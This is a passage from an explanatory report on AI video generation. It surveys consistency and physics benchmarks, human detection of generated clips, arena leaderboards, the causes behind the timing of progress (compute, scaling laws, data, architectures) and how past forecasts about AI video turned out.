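| Shapes hold as the view changes | 58.2 | 64.4 | 43.8 | 21.8 |
| Actions have the right effect | 34.5 | 38.5 | 34.5 | 33.9 |
| A requested change happens | 8.1 | 19.4 | 22.7 | 24.2 |

Sora was best at keeping clothes and faces the same and worst at changing something on request. Part of the difference may come from the test. Sora's clips lasted five seconds, while those from Kling and CogVideoX lasted about ten, which left more time for errors. Unlike Sora, the other three models also received prompts that a separate program had rewritten in more detail.

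All four models did badly when something had to change. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because training captions rarely describe how an object's colour or position changes during a clip. Films need such changes as much as they need stable coats and faces, since a candle should burn down and a glass should empty as someone drinks.

The four models date from 2024, so these results don't cover the leading systems of 2026.

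### Predicting real experiments

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) compared generated video with film of real events. The researchers filmed 66 physical experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, twice each from three angles. In their test, Physics-IQ, a model receives a picture from just before the outcome and generates the next five seconds. Models that accept video can receive up to three seconds of footage instead.

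A program then marks the places where the real and generated videos contain motion. If $M_{\text{real}}$ and $M_{\text{gen}}$ are these two sets of places, their overlap is

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|M_{\text{real}}\cap M_{\text{gen}}|}{|M_{\text{real}}\cup M_{\text{gen}}|}$$

which is 1 if everything moves in the right places and 0 if nothing does. Two variants also take into account when the motion happens and how much of it there is, and a fourth measure compares pixel values. The combined score is scaled so that the second filming of an experiment gets 100 when compared with the first. Models therefore don't lose points for chance differences that occur even between two real runs.

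The best score was 29.5, for a version of Google's VideoPoet that was given video as input. Among models given a single image, Runway's Gen-3 scored highest, at 22.8, and Sora lowest, at 10.0. Sora lost points partly because it often cut to another view, although the prompts specified a fixed camera.

Sora's clips were nevertheless the hardest to identify as generated. When the AI model Gemini 1.5 Pro had to pick the generated clip from a pair, it was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 74.8% of the time for Gen-3. Motamed and colleagues conclude that realism and physical accuracy are unrelated. Eight models are too few to rule out a relationship, but individual clips show that a video can look realistic and still be physically wrong. In a Gen-3 clip of someone lowering a burning match into water, every frame looks good, but a candle appears out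 of nowhere.

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, audited the test and found unclear prompts for 69 of its 198 test videos. In 59, they found motion that had nothing to do with the experiment. They also ran six newer models on the original version, which allows a direct comparison with the earlier results. All of these models started from one picture:

| Model | Physics-IQ score | Tested |
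|---|---|---|
| Sora | 10.0 | By January 2025 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 14.8 | By January 2025 |
| Runway Gen-3 | 22.8 | By January 2025 |
| Sora 2 | 42.8 | October 2025, one run |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | April 2026 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 2026 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 2026 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 2026 |

Wan 2.2 scored 12.6 points higher than the best single-picture model in the first study. That is clear progress, but all of these models still score far below 100.

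Sora 2's score fell from 42.8 to 13.5 between October and December 2025 and was still about as low in April. Rädsch and colleagues confirmed the drop but did not identify its cause. When they rewrote the prompts, partly to describe the fixed camera more clearly, the April score doubled to 25.3, so unwanted camera movement explains a good part of the low result. A company can also change a service without renaming it, so a score applies only to the version tested.

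With corrected videos, better prompts and a new formula, the six models scored between 25.3 and 34.8. Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, behind Grok Imagine Video and HunyuanVideo 1.5. The test is therefore better at showing that models still fall far short than at ranking those with similar scores.

### Physical laws or similar examples

A low Physics-IQ score doesn't show what a model has learned. To study this, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video diffusion models on simulated scenes in which simple shapes moved and collided according to exact laws, and reported the results in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*. Because they knew everything in the training videos, they could test the models on situations that the videos didn't include.

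With larger models and more data, predictions became almost perfect for situations like those in training and improved for new combinations of familiar objects and events. But scaling up did not make predictions accurate for situations outside the training range, such as objects moving at unfamiliar speeds. The models imitated the most similar training example instead of applying a general law. Colour mattered most in determining similarity, followed by size, speed and shape. If the red objects in the training videos were all squares, a red ball could turn into a square.

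OpenAI attributed Sora's consistency to scale. Kang and colleagues found results compatible with that for ordinary scenes, because a huge collection of videos contains something similar to most things people ask for. But they conclude that scale alone is not enough for a model to learn physical laws, so unusual events should remain difficult to generate.

Motamed and colleagues are more optimistic. They emphasise that models in simulated worlds have learned specific physical laws when given enough data, and they expect larger and more varied video collections to improve physical accuracy. They leave open whether a model can learn physics fully without interacting with the world.

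Zheng and colleagues suggest that physical laws "may not be so challenging". In VBench-2.0, the three models with rewritten prompts scored between 57% and 83% on mechanics, materials and changes caused by heat, while Sora scored between 43% and 65%. But a detailed prompt may describe the outcome. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall only because the prompt describes it falling. Physics-IQ is the better test of whether models have learned physical laws, because its prompts describe the setup but not what happens next, and its scores are much lower.

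The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes, much as Kang and colleagues did, that video models reproduce regularities, such as objects falling and liquids flowing, but that nothing forces them to obey the underlying physical laws.

### Whether people can tell

In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people tried to tell real clips from AI-generated ones and were right 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They judged 18 real clips and 18 generated by Veo 3, LTX Video and Wan VACE, all standardised for length. They did better on historical scenes and on film and media content than on natural environments, which they often mistook for AI.

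The percentage of generated clips that people recognise can be misleading, because someone who calls every clip fake will recognise all of them. It has to be compared with how often people call real clips fake. Three other studies from 2026 provide both figures:

| Study | Generated clips called fake | Real clips called fake | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis events | 60.3% | 22.8% | 37.5 |
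| Reality Perception Gap | 44.5% | 33.1% | 11.4 |
| DF26, hardest generator | 25.2% | 24.0% | 1.2 |

The first row comes from *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), the largest of these studies, which used 16,038 generated videos from nine sources and 1,812 real ones. Three reviewers judged each video and could answer "uncertain". They could also look at 16 still frames from the clip, which may have helped them find errors that a casual viewer would miss.

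In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists judged whether 22 clips were real or fake. They recognised fewer than half of the fakes and mistook a third of the real clips for fakes.

The last row of the table comes from *DF26* (2026), a study of deepfakes. It covers clips from a version of LTX 2.3, the hardest to detect of the generators in the study. People called these clips fake about as often as they called real footage fake, so they could not tell the two apart. Because LTX 2.3 has open weights, this result is relevant to the fourth threshold, a clip hard to tell from filmed footage. But the model started from the first frames of the real videos, so it only had to continue a scene that a camera had already recorded. The result does not extend to clips made from text alone.

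Growing distrust of video could also make detection rates harder to interpret. If people call more real clips fake, the gap between their ratings of real and generated clips will shrink even if the models don't improve.

### What arena rankings can show

Arena votes provide the most current comparisons, though they measure overall preference instead of consistency. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* uses the Elo formula, under which the chance that model A beats model B is

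$$P(A\text{ wins})=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their scores. Only the difference matters, so adding 200 points to every score would change nothing. A leaderboard needs some reference point, and on this one Seedance 1.5 Pro has exactly 1,000 points with no margin of error.

Scores from different leaderboards can't be compared. Around the middle of 2026, Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse-1.0 were tied at 1,211 in the ranking for video with sound, but scored 1,273 and 1,357 respectively in the ranking without sound. In late September, Utopai X took second place on Artificial Analysis with 1,150, according to 机器之心's *一家影视公司为什么能做出全球第二的视频模型？* (2026). That is lower than all of these earlier scores, which suggests that the scale or the list of models changed, since the leading models are unlikely to have become worse.

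By November, Artificial Analysis had at least one model with open weights in its top three, as gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) reports. A separate voting site, Arena (2026), put the best open model, MiniMax H3, in 11th place on 1 December. Its leading models were:

| Rank | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 1,541 |
| 2 | Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | 1,514 |
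| 3 | Gemini Omni Flash | 1,511 |
| 4 | Kling 4.0 | 1,505 |
| 5 | Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | 1,487 |
| 6 | Seedance 2.5 | 1,487 |

MiniMax H3 has 1,456 points, 85 fewer than the leader, which means that people would prefer the leader in about 62% of comparisons between the two. Arena describes H3's score as 95% of the leader's, but that percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero.

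The same list allows a fair comparison between older and newer models because it ranks them all on one date. The original Sora was 48th out of 51. Sora 2 Pro was 14th with 1,368 points, which gives Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash about a 73% chance of beating it.

Comparisons between months are less reliable, because a model's score can shift when it faces new opponents, even if the model stays the same. The top score was 1,383 in December 2025, in LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025), an earlier version of the same leaderboard. It was 1,457 in Arena's ranking of 12 May 2026 and 1,541 in December 2026. Over the year, the number of models grew from 26 to 51, and the voters and their prompts may have changed too.

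Models that stay on the list provide a rough check on whether the scale has shifted. OpenAI's highest score was 1,368 in both May and December 2026, while its rank fell from fourth to 14th. This suggests that the scale was fairly stable over those months and that much of the rise in top scores was real.

Small differences in rank mean little even within one month. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) advises readers to treat scores within the margin of error as ties. In its mid-November ranking, Seedance 2.0 was sixth and Seedance 2.5 seventh. By 1 December they had swapped places and were seven points apart.

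## Why it happened when it did

Video models improved in jumps. Diffusion models produced their first video clips in April 2022 and high-definition ones that October. Open models reached the public in 2023. OpenAI showed a minute-long video in February 2024, and within about a year several companies had comparable models for short clips. More computing power, better training data, already trained image models, new architectures and more money could each explain the timing. These causes overlap, but they arrived at different times, so comparing the dates can partly separate their effects.

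### The main systems compared

| System | Date | Frames | Resolution | Parameters | Training clips | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Diffusion Models | Apr 2022 | 64 | 128×128 | – | 10 million | – |
| Make-A-Video | Sep 2022 | 76 | 768×768 | – | 20 million | – |
| Imagen Video | Oct 2022 | 128 | 1280×768 | 11.6 billion | 14 million | – |
| Video LDM | Apr 2023 | 113 | 2048×1280 | 4.1 billion | 10.7 million | – |
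| Stable Video Diffusion | Nov 2023 | 25 | 1024×576 | 1.5 billion | 152 million | – |
| Sora | Feb 2024 | One minute | 1920×1080 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; perhaps above 10²⁵ |
| Movie Gen | Oct 2024 | 256 | 768×768, enlarged to 1080p | 30 billion | 100 million | 1.6×10²⁴ |
| HunyuanVideo | Dec 2024 | 129 | 1280×720 | 13 billion | No total given | – |
| Wan | Feb 2025 | 81 | 1280×720 | 14 billion | No total given | – |
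| Open-Sora 2.0 | 2025 | 129 | 768 pixels | 11 billion | 70 million | About 1.4×10²³ |
| Seaweed-7B | 2025 | – | – | 7 billion | 100 million | About 10²⁴ |
| MAGI-2 | Nov 2026 | 750 | 1080p after enlargement | 480 billion, 28 billion in use | No total given | Not given |

"Not disclosed" means the developer withheld the figure. A dash means only that there is no figure to compare, and the developer may have published one elsewhere.

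The figure for Movie Gen comes from Epoch AI's list of notable models, and Meta's training schedule leads to nearly the same number. The three main training stages processed about 9.2 trillion tokens, and a common rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter and token:

$$6\times(30\times10^{9})\times(9.2\times10^{12})\approx1.7\times10^{24}$$

The rule leaves out the computation for attention, which could roughly double the total for clips this long. Elsewhere, Epoch AI estimates "slightly under" 10²⁵ for Movie Gen, about six times its other figure. The numbers for Open-Sora 2.0 and Seaweed-7B are rough conversions from processor hours, assuming each processor performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum.

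The estimate for Sora is much weaker. Epoch AI placed it above 10²⁵ because Sora's videos looked better than Movie Gen's and OpenAI had more hardware than Meta. Because this estimate infers computing power from quality, it can't be used to show that computing power produced the quality. The premise that Sora's videos looked better is also debatable, since raters in Meta's own test slightly preferred Movie Gen. Epoch AI labels the estimate "Speculative", which in its model database means that it could be off by a factor of up to 30 in either direction. Epoch AI applied the same reasoning to Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3.

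Sand.ai gave no total for the computation used to train MAGI-2. *MAGI-2* reports increases in active parameters and training data that imply roughly 14 times the computation of the August preview, if the company measures data in tokens.

These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that such runs took about 10% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The rest went to experiments and other research, much of which a competitor can skip once it knows what works.

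### More computing power

Before diffusion took over, Microsoft's NÜWA generated both images and video from tokens. Epoch AI estimates that training it in November 2021 took 7.2×10²¹ operations. Less than three years later, Movie Gen took about 220 times as many, an increase of 6.6 times a year. Training compute for notable AI models in general grew 4.4 times a year. Video seems to have been catching up, though two systems are little evidence for a trend.

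Companies already had enough hardware before 2024, so hardware alone can't explain why this happened then. Google published PaLM, a language model, in April 2022, the same month as the first video diffusion paper. Training PaLM took 2.5×10²⁴ operations, roughly as many as Movie Gen. Google therefore had the hardware for a training run of that size two and a half years before Movie Gen, but nobody yet knew how to use that much computation to produce good video.

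GANs, the older design, weren't short of computing power by the standards of the time. Training the larger version of StyleGAN3, an image GAN from June 2021, took 2.4×10²¹ operations. That is about 31 times the figure for one version of the 2020 diffusion model by Ho, Jain and Abbeel, and four times the figure for the largest diffusion transformer that Peebles and Xie trained. These models learned from different pictures, so the figures don't allow an exact comparison of efficiency. *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists unstable training among GANs' problems. A GAN's generator trains against a second network that keeps changing, while a diffusion model learns to estimate noise that the program itself added. That fixed target probably made larger training runs less risky.

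Open-Sora 2.0's final training run took less than half of the 3.4×10²³ operations that Epoch AI estimates for DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image model of April 2022, yet it scored within 0.7 points of Sora on VBench. With 2025 methods, the computing power used for an image model in 2022 could therefore have trained a model that makes good five-second clips. The comparison understates the computing power Open-Sora needed, because it started from a finished image model and another company's autoencoder, and VBench no longer separates good models well. Even so, much of what was missing in 2022 seems to have been knowledge of how to build video models.

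More computation explains a good part of the improvement within each design. Imagen Video got better with each increase in size, and OpenAI's example clips improved as training continued.

### What the scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's loss falls as its size, training data and computation grow. Developers use one to choose the size of a model before they pay for a large run. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, worked partly at Kuaishou, the company behind Kling. They found that the best size for a given budget follows

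$$N_{\text{opt}}=1.5787\,C^{0.4146}$$

where $C$ is the number of training operations and $N_{\text{opt}}$ the number of parameters. With ten times the computation, the model should be about 2.6 times larger and should train on roughly 3.8 times as many tokens. A second formula gives the loss for any number of parameters $N$ and tokens $T$:

$$L=\left(\frac{T_c}{T}\right)^{0.2917}+\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.3188}+0.4856$$

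Here $T_c$ and $N_c$ are fitted constants, and 0.4856 is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters. Doubling the tokens shrinks the first term by 18%, and doubling the parameters shrinks the second by 20%.

Yin and colleagues fitted these formulas to small models with 17 million to 260 million parameters. They found that video models are more sensitive than language models to batch size (how much data the model processes before each update) and learning rate (the size of the update). Using the same mediocre settings at every model size made large models look like a better choice than they were, so the team also fitted formulas for the best settings. When they trained two larger models, with 720 million and 1.07 billion parameters, the losses came within 0.15% and 0.03% of the predictions.

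The main gain is a prediction for a budget of 10²² operations, 17 times the largest budget tested. With that budget, the improved law predicts that a model with 39.9% fewer parameters would reach a similar loss, and generating video would take 40.1% less computation. The paper likens this budget to the resources behind Movie Gen, but Movie Gen used about 160 times as much by Epoch AI's lower figure. The experiments covered only low-resolution video and did not examine how resolution or frame rate changes the law.

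Later studies recommend different splits. Tencent's experiments for HunyuanVideo suggested a model 2.3 times larger for ten times the computation. *Chimera*, by Ge, Jiang and colleagues at Adobe (2026), found that 3.4 to 3.6 times larger was best for video and 3.0 to 3.3 times for images. Each group used its own architecture and data, so a developer can't simply borrow another's formula.

These laws predict loss, which says little directly about whether a coat keeps its colour. OpenAI had called Sora's ability to keep track of hidden objects a product of scale without publishing measurements. Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, came closer to testing such a claim. They trained models of twelve sizes from scratch on footage from car cameras, in clips of about 2.5 seconds. These are the results for five of them, where lower is better in every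 column:

| Parameters | Loss | FID of single frames | FVD, usual features | FVD, VideoMAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.1153 | 26.9 | 176 | 198 |
| 135 million | 0.0967 | 10.7 | 68 | 117 |
| 447 million | 0.0886 | 8.7 | 48 | 99 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.0828 | 5.6 | 34 | 89 |
| 9 billion | 0.0781 | 4.9 | 37 | 76 |

The largest model scored slightly worse than the next largest on ordinary FVD but better when FVD used features from VideoMAE, a network related to the one that proved more sensitive to flicker. Besnier and colleagues also show videos of a difficult scene that last five seconds, twice as long as the training clips. Models with fewer than 20 million parameters soon failed to keep objects consistent, and the one with 1.1 billion broke down after about 2.5 seconds. Only the 9-billion-parameter model stayed coherent to the end. One chosen scene can't show how reliable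 that model is, but the results support OpenAI's view that consistency improves with scale, at least for driving footage.

Before training the largest model, the team predicted a loss of 0.0753. The actual loss was only 3.6% higher, but the improvement over the 1.1-billion-parameter model was 0.0047, or 63% of the predicted 0.0075. The team had to lower the learning rate partway through to keep training stable, which may account for the shortfall.

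### Footage and captions

Developers trained models on 10 million to 20 million clips in 2022 and on 152 million for Stable Video Diffusion in November 2023. The count then stopped rising. Movie Gen used about 100 million clips and Open-Sora 2.0 about 70 million, yet both made longer and better video than Stable Video Diffusion. More training clips may therefore help explain the progress of 2023, but not the jump that followed.

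Besnier and colleagues directly tested how much new footage matters. They trained a 135-million-parameter model on the same number of samples drawn from ever smaller collections. Cutting the footage from 5,500 hours to 55 raised the loss only from 0.0939 to 0.0980. The loss rose sharply at 5.5 hours, when the model processed each clip nearly 2,000 times. The result may not hold for more varied video, because the footage showed roads, which look much alike, and a larger model would probably need more variety. Still, it suggests that developers could have done more with the footage they had.

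The arrival of better captions matches Sora's release date more closely. OpenAI's image model DALL·E 3 used long machine-written captions in October 2023, and Sora used the same method four months later. But when Meta compared captions for Movie Gen, the better ones helped clips follow the prompt and left overall quality unchanged. Better captions can explain why Sora handled long descriptions well, but they explain much less about why its objects stayed consistent over time.

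The choice of footage may matter most for scenes with several shots. Stable Video Diffusion and Movie Gen were trained on single shots. *MAGI-2* reports that Sand.ai instead kept frequent cuts, complex movement and scenes with several people in the main training data, so that it would have fewer basic faults to repair later. The company published no comparison, but the choice of footage is a plausible reason why models learned to handle cuts later than single shots.

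### Finished image models

Stable Diffusion took about 5×10²² operations to train, according to Epoch AI. Anyone who built a video model on it in 2023 didn't have to repeat that training. This is the best explanation for why ModelScope reached the public in March 2023, less than a year after the first video diffusion paper. It also explains why groups with modest budgets could compete. In NVIDIA's test on driving videos, starting from an image model also cut FVD by more than half.

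The April 2022 model learned from video clips and still images together, so it did not start from a trained image model. By 2024, starting from one was also less of an advantage for companies that could train everything themselves. Meta trained Movie Gen on images first, but that stage accounted for only about 5% of the tokens the model processed. Besnier and colleagues skipped image training altogether, although they used Wan's autoencoder.

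Borrowing from image models enabled the advances in video generation in 2023, but it also helped keep clips short. *Video Generation Models Explosion 2024*, a review by an NVIDIA researcher, points out that Video LDM and Stable Video Diffusion compressed each frame separately because they had inherited an autoencoder designed for images. They couldn't take advantage of the repetition between frames, so long clips required a lot of computation.

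### Latent space and transformers

Generating video in latent space took less computation, and the timing is consistent with this having helped open models spread in 2023. Imagen Video had already reached 1280×768 in October 2022 by working directly on pixels, so high definition didn't require latent space.

The timing of the diffusion transformer fits Sora's unusually well. Peebles and Xie published the architecture in December 2022. On the day OpenAI announced Sora, Peebles posted that he and Tim Brooks had been working on it there for a year (*Video Generation Models Explosion 2024* reproduces the post), so they must have started within about two months of the paper.

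Earlier systems already had Sora's main ingredients. Phenaki had combined compression over time with a transformer in 2022. W.A.L.T, a model from December 2023, added a form of diffusion transformer and trained on images and video together. The review *Video Generation Models Explosion 2024* says researchers still generally thought video was far from ready for products. OpenAI seems to have added scale. According to the review, transformers helped with this because video researchers could reuse the methods that language-model developers had worked out for splitting one model across many processors.

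That makes it hard to separate architecture from computing power, since the architecture determined how well developers could use the computing power. Ge and colleagues measured this effect with Chimera, a model in which most layers have each token update a running memory of fixed size instead of attending to every other token. The complete design reached the training loss of a Wan-style model with full attention using 7.3 times less computation. At the pace between NÜWA and Movie Gen, training computation took about a year to grow by that factor.

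Chimera trained on five-second clips but could generate 30-second videos. Its FID in the last five seconds was 6.5% worse, compared with more than 50% for earlier models. FID measures the quality of single frames, so it would not detect a person's clothes changing during the video.

Full spacetime attention may not have been necessary either. Besnier and colleagues used factorised attention, and their largest model still kept its driving scene coherent for five seconds. Nobody has published a comparison of the two on videos as long as Sora's.

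### Money and researchers

Until 2024, the largest training runs were mostly for language. In October of that year, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counted 221 models known to have been trained with more than 10²³ operations, and 198 of them were language models. The other 23 were for images, video, biology, robotics and games.

Sora changed labs' priorities. *Video Generation Models Explosion 2024* dates serious scaling at many labs to Sora's announcement, and in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, OpenAI's researchers say Sora popularised diffusion transformers for video. The investment firm BOND, using Epoch AI's data, reported that releases of large video models were growing 120% a year as of May 2025. That count includes models that handle video among other things, so it overstates the number of dedicated video generators.

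Hardware was also becoming easier to get. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes a surge in the computing power of AI chips sold in 2023, followed by growth of about 2.5 times a year.

This influx explains why Movie Gen, HunyuanVideo and Wan appeared within five months of one another. It can't explain the breakthroughs of 2022, which came before it, or Sora, which set it off by showing competitors that an expensive training run was likely to succeed.

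### Did video simply follow images?

There is a simpler account, in which image generation made the discoveries and video copied them a little later. The record of borrowed methods supports it:

| Method | Image model | Video model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion recipe | June 2020 | Video Diffusion Models, April 2022 | 22 months |
| Diffusion in latent space | December 2021 | MagicVideo, November 2022 | 11 months |
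| Diffusion transformer | December 2022 | W.A.L.T, December 2023 | 12 months |
| Detailed machine-written captions | October 2023 | Sora, February 2024 | 4 months |

Wang and colleagues describe MagicVideo as an early response to the large amount of computation that Imagen Video and Make-A-Video required. On this account, video could be expected to follow a year or two after images became convincing in 2022, so the 2024 timing needs no special explanation.

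The opposing case is that methods borrowed from image models left the hardest parts of video generation unsolved. An image model doesn't have to compress time, keep a person's appearance consistent after they pass behind a pillar, or continue from its own flawed output. Video also needed far more computation. Epoch AI's figure for Movie Gen is 32 times its figure for Stable Diffusion 3, a leading image model from the same year. In mid-2025, Epoch AI knew of no image model above 10²⁵ operations and noted that some near the top of the rankings came from developers with modest resources. If video had only been late, the amount of computation that worked for images should have been enough for video too.

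If video simply follows images, as one of the two accounts holds, a model that makes good single frames should also make consistent video. NVIDIA's test of Video LDM's upscaler contradicts this, because training the upscaler on video greatly improved FVD but barely changed the quality of single frames. The failure of frame-by-frame editing is also evidence against it.

Long video is further evidence. Image models were already good in 2023, yet researchers were still working out in 2025 and 2026 how to stop errors from building up over the length of a video. Methods they used, such as Self Forcing, have no counterpart in image generation. The scaling results are less decisive. Ge and colleagues found somewhat different scaling laws for images and video, but the laws are similar enough to suggest that both kinds of model learn in much the same way.

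The lag behind images therefore accounts well for how frames look and for why attractive clips of a few seconds arrived in 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't account for a minute of consistent video. For that, developers also had to compress video across time and connect distant frames, and both ideas were available in some form by the end of 2022. The remaining delay before Sora seems to reflect the time a small team took to combine known methods more than a wait for hardware or one missing invention. The team worked at a company willing to pay for a large training run before anyone had shown that it would work.

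## What researchers and companies predicted

Researchers, investors and film-makers have made forecasts about AI video. The table compares the forecasts that had an exact or approximate deadline with events up to early December 2026.

| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, in a survey | 2016 | Even chance that AI can turn a video of a scene into one from a new angle | 2026 | Met early, according to two graders |
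| AI researchers, in a survey | 2022 | The same | 2027 | Perhaps already met when they answered |
| David Holz, founder of Midjourney | August 2022 | High-resolution content in real time at 30 frames a second | August 2024 | 24 frames a second in August 2025 |
| Sequoia Capital, an investment firm | September 2022 | A Pixar film from text | "Multiple decades" | Open |
| Joe Russo, film director | April 2023 | The first completely AI movie | April 2025 | Missed, if "completely" rules out human direction |
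| Tianwei Yin, video researcher | Late 2025 | Five minutes of generated video | End of 2026 | Met in research, while commercial clips reach 30 seconds |

### A survey question that came close

In 2016, Katja Grace asked leading AI researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, and 352 of them answered. One task was to take a short video of a scene and build a 3D model good enough to make a realistic video of the same scene from a substantially different angle. For example, given a video of a walk through a house, a system might have to produce a video of a walk along a very different path. The median answers were a 10% chance within 5 years (by 2021), a 50% chance within 10 years (by 2026) and a 90% chance within 20 years (by 2036).

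The survey asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to, even if none did. A task may therefore have become feasible a year or more before its first public demonstration.

Levermore (2023) graded the forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. To allow for the year in the definition of "feasible", Levermore counted a task as feasible after five and a half years if a lab had publicly done it by the time of grading. The video task met this criterion. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander also listed the task as achieved and gave the date as 2021.

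Both graders therefore put the task years ahead of the researchers' median. That makes it a poor forecast by the measure Levermore used, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability $f_i$ that the forecasters gave and the outcome $o_i$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't):

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Levermore rounded the researchers' forecast for the video task down to 10%, so the task scored $(0.1-1)^2=0.81$. Their average score over all 32 tasks was 0.21. It would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and worse still if they had expected every task sooner by the same factor. Levermore counted ten tasks as having become feasible, while the researchers' answers implied about nine.

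Respondents do not seem to have treated the video task differently from many others. It was one of 13 tasks, out of 32, with median forecasts of 5 years for a 10% chance of feasibility and 10 years for a 50% chance. The group also included assembling any Lego set and beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres. Levermore judged that four of the 13 (31%) had become feasible. A straight line between the two medians gives 14% at five and a half years, so progress on this group was faster than expected, although with so few tasks the difference could be chance.

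### Why the task is not text-to-video

A system that shows a real house from a new angle has to depict it accurately, and the result can be checked against the real rooms. The original video supplies the furniture, the colours and much of the layout, while a text-to-video model has to invent the house from a sentence and keep it consistent. The text-to-video model also has to produce movement, such as a person crossing the room, which the survey question did not require.

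The survey's task and text-to-video generation both require stable geometry. To test Sora's consistency in 2024, researchers used software to rebuild 3D scenes from its clips. But a system could solve the survey's task without being able to make a clip from a prompt, and a good text-to-video model could fail the task by adding a window that the house doesn't have.

None of the 32 tasks involved generating video from text, and neither did the seven added in a later version of the survey. The surveys therefore don't show when AI researchers expected anything like Sora.

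### The later surveys

Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022, and the median date for the video task moved from 2026 to 2027. If the task became feasible in 2021, researchers were predicting that something already possible was five years away. They made the same mistake with other tasks. For example, their median date for AI winning the World Series of Poker was 2027, although an AI program had beaten top poker players in 2019.

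However, Alexander marks the video task as achieved in 2021 in the table for the 2016 survey, but as not yet achieved in the two tables that include the 2022 forecasts. This inconsistency weakens Alexander's grading as evidence for an early date.

Alexander suggests that respondents in both years mainly expressed how hard a task sounded, and that moderately hard tasks always sound five to ten years away. Such answers looked accurate in 2016, when many of these tasks were that far off, and inaccurate in 2022, when some were months away. In the six years between surveys, the predicted date for the typical task became three years later. The date for the video task became only one year later, so the expected wait fell from ten years to five. Researchers had apparently noticed some progress in video, but not enough if the 2021 date is right.

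The next survey took place in October 2023, when anyone could already download ModelScope and make short clips with it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers, with about 250 estimates for each task. Compared with 2022, the expected date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11, and on average it moved one year earlier. Respondents expected six tasks to take more than ten years. The video task was not one of them, so they gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do it by 2033.

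### Real-time generation within two years

David Holz, founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, told The Verge in August 2022 that "within the next year or two" people would be able to make content in real time, at 30 frames a second and in high resolution. The Decoder reported the forecast as two years and included Holz's qualification: "It'll be expensive, but it'll be possible."

Holz made this bold forecast before Make-A-Video and Imagen Video appeared. The systems that come closest to his description all appeared after the later deadline of August 2024. CausVid and Self Forcing were slower and less sharp than he had predicted. Genie 3 reached high definition in August 2025, but at 24 frames a second, six fewer than he had predicted.

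On a loose reading, other systems could also fulfill Holz's prediction. LTX Video can generate frames faster than a cinema shows them, according to ACM, the computing society, but it computes the whole clip before anyone can watch it. Holz also said "content" rather than "video", so a very fast image generator might qualify.

Holz was too pessimistic about cost in one respect, because Self Forcing runs in real time on a single consumer graphics card. Midjourney was not among the leaders. In July 2025 it launched a round-the-clock stream of clips, each only seconds long, from its first video model (Pillay, 2025, in TIME).

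In the same interview, Holz predicted that in ten years people would be able to buy an Xbox with a large AI processor on which "all the games are dreams". The ten years end in 2032, and Genie 3 is an early step towards such games.

### A film from a prompt

In September 2022, the investment firm Sequoia Capital published *Generative AI*, an essay with a chart of when AI models might reach various abilities. Sequoia called everything in the chart from 2025 onwards "just a guess". It also wrote that video models were improving quickly and that research groups were releasing them "as we speak". That was accurate, since Make-A-Video and Imagen Video appeared within weeks.

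The essay's most ambitious claim about video is that people might one day "go from text to Pixar film". Sequoia presented this as a dream about a time "multiple decades out" that might become possible if progress continued at the same rate. The Decoder's *Sequoia Capital bets on generative AI* (2022) repeated the claim and the condition about the rate of progress, but omitted the timescale of multiple decades.

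Sequoia's timescale looks cautious so far. The Hodgson film, which language models mostly directed, came less than four years after the forecast. But the film is far below Pixar's standard and needed a person's corrections, so the forecast remains open. Because the forecast has no firm deadline, it is also almost impossible to prove wrong.

In April 2023, an interviewer from the film site Collider asked Joe Russo, who co-directed *Avengers: Endgame*, how long it would be until the first completely AI movie was released. Russo answered "two years," as quoted in JoBlo's *Joe Russo predicts we’ll see AI movies within two years* (2023).

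Russo also described asking a streaming service for a 90-minute romantic comedy starring realistic copies of the viewer and Marilyn Monroe. JoBlo quotes this as something AI could potentially do, with no date. Russo's two-year forecast, which this example often makes sound absurd, was a reply to a separate question.

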